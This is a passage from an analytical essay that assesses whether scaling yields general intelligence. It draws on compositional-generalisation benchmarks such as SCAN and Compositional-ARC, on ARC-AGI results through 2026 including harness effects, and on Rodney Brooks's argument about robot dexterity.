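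Two benchmarks from 2020 use more natural sentences than SCAN. In COGS, a model must produce the logical form of an English sentence. The benchmark tests, for instance, whether the model can handle a noun as an object when it saw that noun only as a subject in training. In CFQ, a model must write a database query that would answer a question, and the test questions combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, did well on CFQ when the test combinations resembled the training ones and much worse when they didn't.

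Part of the models' apparent failure to compose on COGS was trouble with its notation. In 2023 Wu and colleagues removed irrelevant symbols from the answer format without changing what any answer meant. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models then did much better on new sentence structures.

### What got networks past the tests

Some early successes came from building the missing structure into the network. In 2019 Jonathan Gordon and colleagues designed a network that treats all verbs as interchangeable, so whatever it learns about "walk twice" carries over to "jump twice". A person must specify by hand which words are verbs. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, later tested it on a variant of SCAN, and it solved every version of the task, including those on which ordinary networks did poorly. *Compositional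 generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports large gains from a network that handles grammar and meaning in separate parts.

None of these results came from increasing scale. They are a clear case of the built-in knowledge that Sutton warned against, and a network that depends on a list of SCAN's verbs has no obvious use outside SCAN. Methods that build in less knowledge score lower. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, wrote a program that finds templates such as "_ around _ twice" in the training commands and replaces the verbs and directions with numbered slots. A small ordinary transformer trained on the resulting data reached 47.8% on the "jump" test and about 20% on "around right".

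Zhou and colleagues (2022) reported the most striking pass, by a general language model, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked the model to split each command into easier ones and solve those in order, adding each answer to the prompt before the next question. One prompt contained 8 examples of splitting and another contained 14 examples of translating. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the procedure with "look around right thrice and walk twice", which the model breaks into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model has already translated the second command when it reaches the third.

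OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% on SCAN with least-to-most prompting, where the examples show how to split a problem into parts, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). It scored 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples show reasoning but not splitting. Two other OpenAI models scored 76.0% and 60.7% with the least-to-most prompts.

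Large-scale pretraining was surely necessary for this result, because a network that starts from random parameters can't learn SCAN from 22 examples. It wasn't sufficient, since the same model with the same parameters went from 16% to 99.7% when people changed the prompt. They added a description of how SCAN works. Its grammar has only 20 rules, and eight examples were enough to convey how to take a command apart. They also made the task easier by having the model answer in Python notation, which a separate script expanded into actions, so the model never had to write out 48 actions in a row. Zhou and colleagues think a model could easily learn to do the expansion too, which is plausible. SCAN had been public for over four years by then and may have been in the training data, though a model that had memorised the answers would probably have scored higher than 16% with the original prompt.

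*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu et al., 2022) is a better source on the effect of size alone. It compares models of different sizes on translating sentences into formal meanings. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models that were fine-tuned (trained further on the task) generally handled new combinations no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. When models were only given examples in the prompt, larger ones did better than smaller ones, but still worse than smaller fine-tuned models. Someone who believes in scale could extrapolate from that improvement and expect prompted models to overtake the fine-tuned ones eventually, though they had not done so in 2022.

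### Practice at combining

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one puzzle "dax" might mean a green circle, "zup" a red circle and "dax fep" three green circles, and the network has to work out that "zup fep" means three red circles. The words mean something else in the next puzzle, so remembering their meanings is useless, and the network can only improve by getting better at inferring rules from a few examples and combining them. After 100,000 such languages, it could handle new ones about as systematically as people did. Lake and Baroni call the method meta-learning for compositionality and regard it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, which it is as far as behaviour goes.

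The network used a standard architecture, but its training tasks were changed, so the result falls outside the fixed-recipe claim. An advocate of the open-recipe claim might cite it as support, because AI companies also train their models on very large collections of tasks. But this network had practised exactly the skill that the researchers tested, so a rule that allows general training but forbids test-specific training would exclude the result.

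*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pictures and compared the result with large models. Each ARC-style puzzle shows coloured objects on a small grid and has three hidden rules. One rule depends on an object's shape (L-shaped objects might move down a cell), one on its colour (green objects might flip over), and one on whether a particular other object is present. Twelve examples show the rules singly and in pairs. The model must then draw what happens to an object when all three rules apply. In an easier version, the model gets three examples of the full combination instead.

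| Model | Saw the full combination | Saw only single rules and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| ARC specialist, 8 billion parameters | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| Meta-learned model, 5.7 million parameters | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The last column is weaker evidence against scale than it looks. A model with under six million parameters beat some of the best-known systems of its day by more than 75 points, but it had trained on about 83,000 puzzles of exactly this form. The general models, including GPT-4o, had only a prompt, and o3-mini ran at its lowest thinking setting. When the researchers briefly trained the ARC specialist on the examples inside the test puzzles, its score rose from 0.7% to 78.2%, so training on the task made the difference for both the specialist and the small model.

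The small model averaged 86.7% over four versions of the data, but this fell to 21.0% without the examples of paired rules. Examples of each rule alone were mostly not enough for it to apply three at once.

### More variety or more size

In the original SCAN experiments a few dozen extra examples with "jump" did what no change of network design had done. Wold and colleagues looked for the property of the training data responsible for effects like this. Their commands consist of two halves joined by "and" or "after". One of eight verbs never appears in the first half during training but always does in the test (with "after", the halves swap roles). They then varied how evenly the verbs were spread over the second half, and measured the spread by its entropy:

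H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of training commands that have the verb v in the second half. H is 0 bits if the verb is always the same and 3 bits if all eight verbs are equally common.

Ordinary networks improved steadily as the entropy H rose. At 1 bit they did poorly. At 2 bits the transformer was close to perfect when all eight verbs appeared with unequal frequency, but scored about 80% when only four appeared. At the highest entropy, networks with no built-in help generalised almost perfectly. Doubling the number of different training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 at the same entropy made little difference. Wold and colleagues also found that larger networks did no better, but they noticed this while choosing settings for networks of a few million parameters at most, so it is weak evidence about scale.

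If variety is what matters, adding data may still help, because a larger collection of web text usually contains more distinct combinations as well as more words. Finding out which is responsible requires varying them separately. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) did this for image models in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* and found that diversity, not sheer quantity, drove the improvement. *Analyzing the Scalability of Machine Learning on a Compositional Task* (2020), an earlier study on extended versions of CFQ, however, found that more data kept helping when model size and training steps were fixed, although new combinations stayed hard at every amount of data.

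The most direct support for believers comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025). *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that enlarging the data and the model is enough to make a standard network generalise across tasks built from shared parts, provided that the training examples sufficiently cover the space of tasks. Wold's and Uselis's groups found something similar, so the studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The result counts as scaling if ordinary text supplies that coverage, but if an engineer has to construct it, the success is partly due to the engineer.

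*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) determines exactly how much coverage is enough for a deliberately simple task. The network receives three symbols. A lookup table turns the first two into a hidden symbol, and a second table turns the hidden symbol and the third one into the answer. Because both tables are random, the only regularity the network can learn is that some opening pairs have led to the same answers whenever the third symbol was the same. It can then treat those pairs as interchangeable. An input is covered if swaps of this kind connect it to an example in the training data.

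They proved that the number of training examples needed for perfect accuracy grows as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

with k standing for how many times two pairs must have behaved alike before the network trusts the match. The exponent therefore lies between 2 and 2.5. In their experiments it came out at 2.26, which means that ten times as many symbols require about 180 times as much data. With a third table in the chain it was 2.58, or about 380 times as much. Enlarging the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters left the exponents where they were.

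This is the clearest evidence so far that extra parameters can't replace the right data. But it is less damaging to scaling than "worse than quadratic" sounds. Each table has n² cells, and no learner can know a random cell's content without some evidence about it, so even a perfectly systematic learner would need data growing roughly as n². Language is also far from random, and Chang and colleagues point to regularities that a learner could use in real tasks, such as the same operation appearing at several points in a chain.

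Writing out the intermediate symbols cut the exponent for three tables from 2.58 to 1.76 (a value below 2 probably reflects the limited range of n tested), and chains of two, three and five tables then had nearly the same exponent. But when one symbol influenced the answer by two routes, the networks fell short of perfect accuracy even after training on nearly every possible combination, and neither writing out the steps nor using a network with 1.5 billion parameters fixed this.

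### New in form, familiar in effect

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, suspect that many earlier models passed because of how people divided the data. They trained small transformers to apply chains of two to six functions to strings of letters. Some networks learned from final answers only, and others also learned to write down every intermediate result. When the functions were chosen so that no two chains were equivalent, the final-answer networks scored exactly 0% on new chains, even chains of two. The step-by-step networks were nearly perfect on new chains of the length they had trained on, but did worse the more a chain's length differed from that.

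The final-answer networks appeared to do well with everyday functions such as sorting and filtering because different chains of these functions often give the same result. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order, so a network that has learned one chain has the answer to the other. Accuracy was 70% when every test chain had an equivalent in the training set and 4% when none did. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of computer programs. For most functions, the model improved only if the fine-tuning data included another program that did the same job. The researchers propose calling a test combination new only if its overall effect is new.

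Overlap between the training and test sets can't explain much of the 99.8% accuracy on SCAN's random split. "Run and walk" and "walk after run" call for the same actions, and over 99% of SCAN commands have an equivalent of this kind, so most commands in a random fifth have an equivalent in the training set. But when Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 4% of the commands, few test commands had an equivalent in the training set, and the network still got about 93% right.

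Pretrained models have done badly on some tests that do control for familiar parts. In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) generated questions that combine several relations and asked models to write a database query for each. One question asks who is both a parent of Malia Obama and married to a child of Marian Shields Robinson. They scored answers by F1, which is 1 if the query returns exactly the right results and 0 if it returns none of them. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 when its training included questions up to three quarters as complex as the full pattern, 0.26 at one half and 0.09 at one quarter. Some of the errors could come from not knowing the database's vocabulary, so another version of the test included worked examples of all the parts in the prompt. The best score in that version was 0.57.

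All the general-purpose models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Compositional-ARC would be an easy first test for current models, because a program generates its puzzles and a tester can make fresh ones. The obvious change to the original set-up would be to remove any limit on how long the models reason.

### What the SCAN case decides

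The 1.2% score from 2017 and the 99.7% score from 2022 measure different things. "Jump" was a meaningless symbol to Lake and Baroni's networks, and the researchers knew every example the networks had been trained on. Code-davinci-002 had already been trained on an unknown amount of English in which people jump twice, jump to the left and jump after running. It may have built each answer from its parts, but the test could no longer show that the combinations were new to it. For this reason, Vegner and colleagues think claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train small and large networks from scratch on the same commands. A test of pretrained models would need invented words and rules, as in the "dax" puzzles.

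The SCAN results do not contradict the loss claim, which concerns average prediction error on text similar to the training set. SCAN measures accuracy on commands that researchers chose because they were unlike the training set.

The SCAN results don't settle the fixed-recipe claim. The original failures can't refute it, because the networks were tiny and nobody had specified a budget. Nor do the later passes support it, since each involved a new architecture, a helpful prompt, special training tasks or better-chosen data. The flat curves from Qiu's and Chang's groups are evidence against the idea that more parameters alone produce systematicity, although Chang's stop at 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

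The open-recipe claim did better. Standard transformers can combine known parts after suitable practice, or when they write out their steps, so anyone who concluded from SCAN that networks would never do this without hand-built machinery was wrong. Supporters of the claim can't yet credit this success to scale, because people chose the puzzles, wrote the prompts and decided that the steps should be visible. In the one study that credits scale directly, the models needed training data that already covered the tasks.

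## The ARC puzzles, 2019 to 2026

Networks passed SCAN once someone arranged training data that covered the right combinations. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to successes of this kind in general, arguing that a developer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can give a system as much skill as he likes. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, so measuring it requires accounting for the range of tasks, how far they differ from anything the system has met, what it knew at the start, and how much practice it had. On this definition, if two systems become equally good at the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

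*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people ordinarily mean by the word. The first point is enough for testing the fixed-recipe claim, because that claim covers every cognitive skill, and learning an unfamiliar rule from a few examples is surely one of them.

Nobody can list everything an adult already knows, so Chollet looked for tasks in which such knowledge hardly matters. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) assumes only what people seem to be born with or learn very early, such as some basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid.

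In one of the public puzzles, green lines run across a black background. In the "after" grids, yellow fills every area that the green lines enclose, while areas with a gap in the border stay black. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles shouldn't help much. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs contests on the puzzles and keeps the official test sets private. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average time people need for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at about 30 seconds.

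### Five years of low scores, then o3

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations by brute force. Language models scored lower than this for four years. The scores below come from Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) and from ARC Prize's earlier test of o1.

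| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | near 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 14% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 18% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle (December 2024) | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |

Small specialised systems were improving too. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a model is briefly trained on each puzzle's example pairs before it answers. But o3 was a general model from a large company, and its score rose more in three months than the GPT series' score had in four years.

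Three things separated o3 from GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length. It also used far more inference compute. The 1,024-sample run used 172 times as much as the 6-sample run and cut the failures from 24.3% to 12.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person. Finally, OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed because the public set exists for practice. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had contributed.

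Chollet concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", and he seems to have been right. More than a year later, the foundation reported that the newest base models, which lack trained reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. His claim that "architecture is everything" is harder to accept. In the same post he admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 worked, and he described a different way of training and a long search for an answer, neither of which requires a new network architecture.

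The loss claim does not cover puzzles, so the ARC results do not bear on it. ARC-AGI-1 is the strongest evidence so far against the fixed-recipe claim, with next-token prediction as the objective, but it does not refute it. Nobody had specified a compute budget in advance, and Claude's 14% suggests that scores were rising slowly even without long reasoning. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o is also a poor test of size, because tmychow estimates that GPT-4o was several times smaller.

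The o3 result supported the open-recipe claim, because that recipe includes reinforcement learning and longer thinking. The support would have been stronger if OpenAI had not trained o3 on the practice puzzles.

A high score doesn't require a large model either. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites a puzzle-solving network with only 7 million parameters that reaches 45%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds systems with similar accuracy that differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. These specialized systems don't count against the scaling hypothesis, since scale might be sufficient for general intelligence without being necessary, but they show that an ARC score alone is poor evidence of general ability.

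### Harder grids

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but the rules take several steps or depend on working out what a symbol in the grid stands for. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who needed about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as for the first version.

The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%, at a compute cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). An NVIDIA team trained a model of 4 billion parameters on machine-made puzzles and then used test-time training. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The contest systems have to run offline. For the large commercial models, The Decoder was already describing both versions of the puzzles as effectively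 saturated in March 2026.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses an open-source language model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics cards. Several copies of the model write small programs to transform the grids, test them separately, and pass the results to another copy that inspects and revises them. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than any single component. Someone who believes that scale alone is enough can answer that none of these choices would have worked with the language models of 2022, which is probably true.

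The foundation attributes part of the rise to training on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions by program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, little in the test is new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with both grid versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". It cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)". The number 3 stands for green in ARC files, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the training set included ARC data, but weaker evidence that anyone deliberately mass-produced puzzles, because the same code appears all over the public web.

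*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that draws correct grids for ARC-AGI-1 has learned each rule well enough to reuse it in closely related tasks. Someone who understood a rule about green borders, for example, could also describe it or spot a grid that breaks it. The ordinary ARC score doesn't measure this, because the model only has to draw the answer.

ARC-AGI-2 leaves the open-recipe claim about as unsettled as SCAN did. The systems succeeded, but people may have supplied the coverage that made this possible. The results don't support the fixed-recipe claim, since the leading contest systems all relied on more than an enlarged text predictor.

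### Games without instructions

On 25 March 2026 the foundation replaced the still grids with games. In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. One game, known publicly only as tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover this. An AI model gets the grid as text and a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

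The designers tried to make the games unfamiliar. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They treated two games as too similar if a program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also required that a player pressing keys at random win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are for the contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

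Scoring depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, the model's score is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it lasts.

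The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't affect it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people could solve each one. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public set.

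Even against 48%, the first results for AI were dismal. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, and the best models of Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%. According to *Tycho* (2026), no model released up to June did better than 1.52% in the foundation's standard set-up. Then the scores rose quickly:

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
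| Claude Opus 4.8 (by June) | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | |

All of these are for the semi-private games. Faisal's report is the source for the December results.

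### One model, two scores

A harness is the software around a model in a test, and in ARC-AGI-3 it determines what the model can remember. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, called the score scandalous. The score also puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two features of the standard harness that lowered Sol's score. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from that record. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about forty grids. When OpenAI reran the public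 games with the reasoning kept and old history summarised ("compaction") instead of cut, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 had played the harder semi-private games. But Chollet accepted the main point. He said a harness is not allowed if someone built it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark into it, but general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them and the cost.

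In September the foundation began publishing two scores for each model where it could. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide which notes to keep. The provider's harness (ARC Prize calls it the Provider Adapter) preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

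| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra scored almost as well with no extended reasoning as with the maximum. Without that memory, more reasoning helped a great deal, presumably because the model had to reconstruct the game at every turn. Oddly, no reasoning beat low reasoning by 18 points in the standard harness. This may be because a model without a private reasoning channel thinks in its visible reply, which the harness does carry forward.

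The 62.7% score measures how Astra compares with other companies' models under equal conditions, and how well it manages on its own notes. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored higher on that measure. The 99.9% score measures what the system can do as its customers use it. This second score is the relevant one for the open-recipe claim, because the claim allows ordinary engineering, OpenAI had not developed these settings for ARC, and people also remember what they were thinking one move ago.

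Models can score far higher with harnesses made for these games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against the moves so far, and use it to plan. *Tycho* reports another such system that reached 100% on the public games in July. The foundation doesn't count results like these, because anyone building a harness can look at the public games first. In its own trial, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

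It also predicted in April that the best general ideas from such harnesses would end up inside the models, as step-by-step prompting had with o1. This seems to have happened with Astra, whose notes tracked objects, rules and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own.

### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, the designers expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. They thought a model might finish a game, but only after much more trial and error. With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize reported in the same post that its hypothesis had failed.

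Some of Astra's lead may come from the test conditions. The testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for using fewer moves, and they had about 20 minutes, while Astra had no time limit between moves. Nobody tells the models how the foundation will score them either, though. People are still cheaper, at roughly $13 for each game a tester attempted, compared with about $340 a game for the 99.9% run, which cost $18,817 for 55 games.

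A more serious reservation is that Chollet's definition counts all of a system's experience, while the action count covers only experience inside the game. The count omits whatever Astra learned in training, which matters unless that training contained nothing much like the games. The foundation had warned in April that developers could train on large numbers of machine-generated lookalikes. The foundation's report on Astra does not describe the data OpenAI used to train the model.

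If there was no such training, the result is the best support for the open-recipe claim in the ARC record. A general system learned hidden games faster than the people who set the baseline, six months after the best score was 0.5%. The harness can't explain that, because scores in the standard harness also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. Whether the gain came "mainly by growing" is unknown, because nobody has published what an enlarged version of the March models would have scored.

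The contest entries suggest that much of the ability no longer needs a very large system. Frieder's compressed model scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with a single graphics card, by testing guesses about each game and saving the confirmed rules in files. Astra does not support the fixed-recipe claim, because its developers did not rely on text prediction alone.

### Did the goalposts move?

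ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before it was passed, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 six months. After each pass, the foundation produced a harder test and denied that the result amounted to general intelligence. To someone who believes that scale alone is enough, this looks like moving the goalposts. The foundation replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target".

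ARC Prize can fairly say that neither ARC-AGI-2 nor ARC-AGI-3 was a hasty response to o3. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that the second version had been in preparation since 2022 and that work on a third had begun. The pass mark for ARC-AGI-3 was human-level action efficiency on unseen games, and it did not change. In September, ARC Prize wrote, "Astra clears this bar." It had also said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world.

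The interpretation of a pass has changed, though. In 2019 Chollet argued that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons of general intelligence between people and machines. By the time of o3, it was described as a research tool and "not an acid test". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. If so, the passes are weak evidence of general intelligence, and the years of failure, which doubters often cited, were equally weak evidence against it.

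The residual gap also has a logical weakness as a test. "Some task is still easy for people and hard for AI" is an existential statement, so no number of failed searches can refute it. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when creating such tasks becomes "simply impossible", but nobody can observe that impossibility. Just as a believer in scale should name a budget, Chollet should state how large a team would have to search, and for how long, without finding such a task before he conceded.

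Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and is aiming it at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. All three earlier versions used tasks that untrained members of the public had solved. If ordinary people can't solve the new tasks either, a model's failure will no longer show that it lacks an ability people have, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

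## Skill with hands and objects: the robot evidence

A player can finish an ARC game by pressing keys and clicking, so even a perfect score is no evidence of skill with physical objects. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to make one see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) updates it with the example that language models could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but couldn't write the answer down with a pencil.

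Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot models, explains the paradox partly by evolution. Our ancestors handled objects every day and never had to do calculus, so people are too good with their hands to notice how hard such work is. The skill is also unconscious, so nobody can put it into words. Programmers can't write it as rules, and the web text that language models learn from hardly contains it. If that is right, the paradox comes mostly from missing data and should fade once somebody collects it.

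### Does dexterity count as a cognitive skill?

The fixed-recipe claim covers every cognitive skill, so believers could dismiss all the robot evidence by denying that dexterity is cognitive. They would be right that a physical limit is not a lack of intelligence. A pianist who breaks both wrists is no less intelligent, and a model shouldn't be marked down because its robot has no fingers. But using the hands can also involve solving problems, as when someone pulling a key out of a pocket feels it slip and shifts their grip. It is hard to define intelligence so that it includes playing an unfamiliar video game but excludes using an unfamiliar tin opener.

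A tester can separate skill from hardware by having a person control the robot, seeing only what its cameras show and moving only its motors. If the person can't do the task either, the hardware is at fault and the test is void. If the person can do it and the model can't, the model lacks a skill. The experiment is unnecessary when the hardware clearly can't do the task. For example, Physical Intelligence had a robot whose gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so no person or model could have used it to turn the sleeve right side out.

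This rule counts controlling a given body as a cognitive skill, but not having a good body. Anyone who prefers to exclude dexterity should do so before testing starts, and then can't cite a robot's successes as evidence either. They should also acknowledge that the remaining "general" intelligence couldn't do the job of a nurse or an electrician.

### Brooks's case against learning from video

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks makes the fullest argument that scale will fail here. He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has an interest in the outcome, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

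His target is the plan of companies such as Figure and Tesla to train humanoids on video of people doing chores. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes an arrangement with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to help build a very large training set of this kind. The companies reason by analogy. Learning "end to end", from input straight to finished output, worked for speech, images and language, so it should work for hands. Brooks replies that in none of those three fields did the learning start from raw input:

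- In speech recognition, engineers first boost the high frequencies that matter for consonants, cut the signal into slices of about 25 thousandths of a second, and split it into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineering, which had to establish how far a voice could be compressed before listeners stopped understanding it.
- In image labelling, the pixels go into a grid that keeps neighbours together. A convolutional network then applies the same detectors everywhere, so it recognises a cat in the corner exactly as it would one in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima took this design from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
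- In language, a tokeniser splits up the text first, and each token becomes a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) that places it near tokens with similar uses.

Engineers knew which information to keep from sound, pictures and writing because people had long sent them to others far away. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. Each hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long, though she can see as well as before. A camera doesn't record the sense of touch she lost, and Brooks concludes that no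 amount of video can teach it.

The history is the weaker part of the argument. In 2020 researchers at Google dropped convolution, cut pictures into square patches and fed them to a fairly ordinary transformer, which matched the best convolutional networks once it had enough training images. Preparing text for language models also takes little knowledge of language. A program chooses the tokens by counting, and GPT-style models learn the numbers that represent each token during training, along with all their other parameters. So scale has already replaced some engineered input processing. But it can't replace a signal that nobody recorded, and the argument about touch doesn't depend on the history.

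The match video is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned the movement with touch and then suddenly lost that sense. A robot that never had touch could learn to rely on something else. One reader made a similar point to Brooks, citing a woman born without a sense of touch who manages daily life and a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could identify the objects in a bag they can't see into and pull out the right one. The bag task would make a good test item because vision can't substitute for touch.

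### The forecast, and three limits that need separating

Brooks also made a dated prediction in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, posted on 26 March and covering the years up to 1 January 2036: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He adds that two-legged robots "will remain too unsafe to be in close proximity to real humans" unless someone develops "new types of mechanical systems". He scores his predictions every January.

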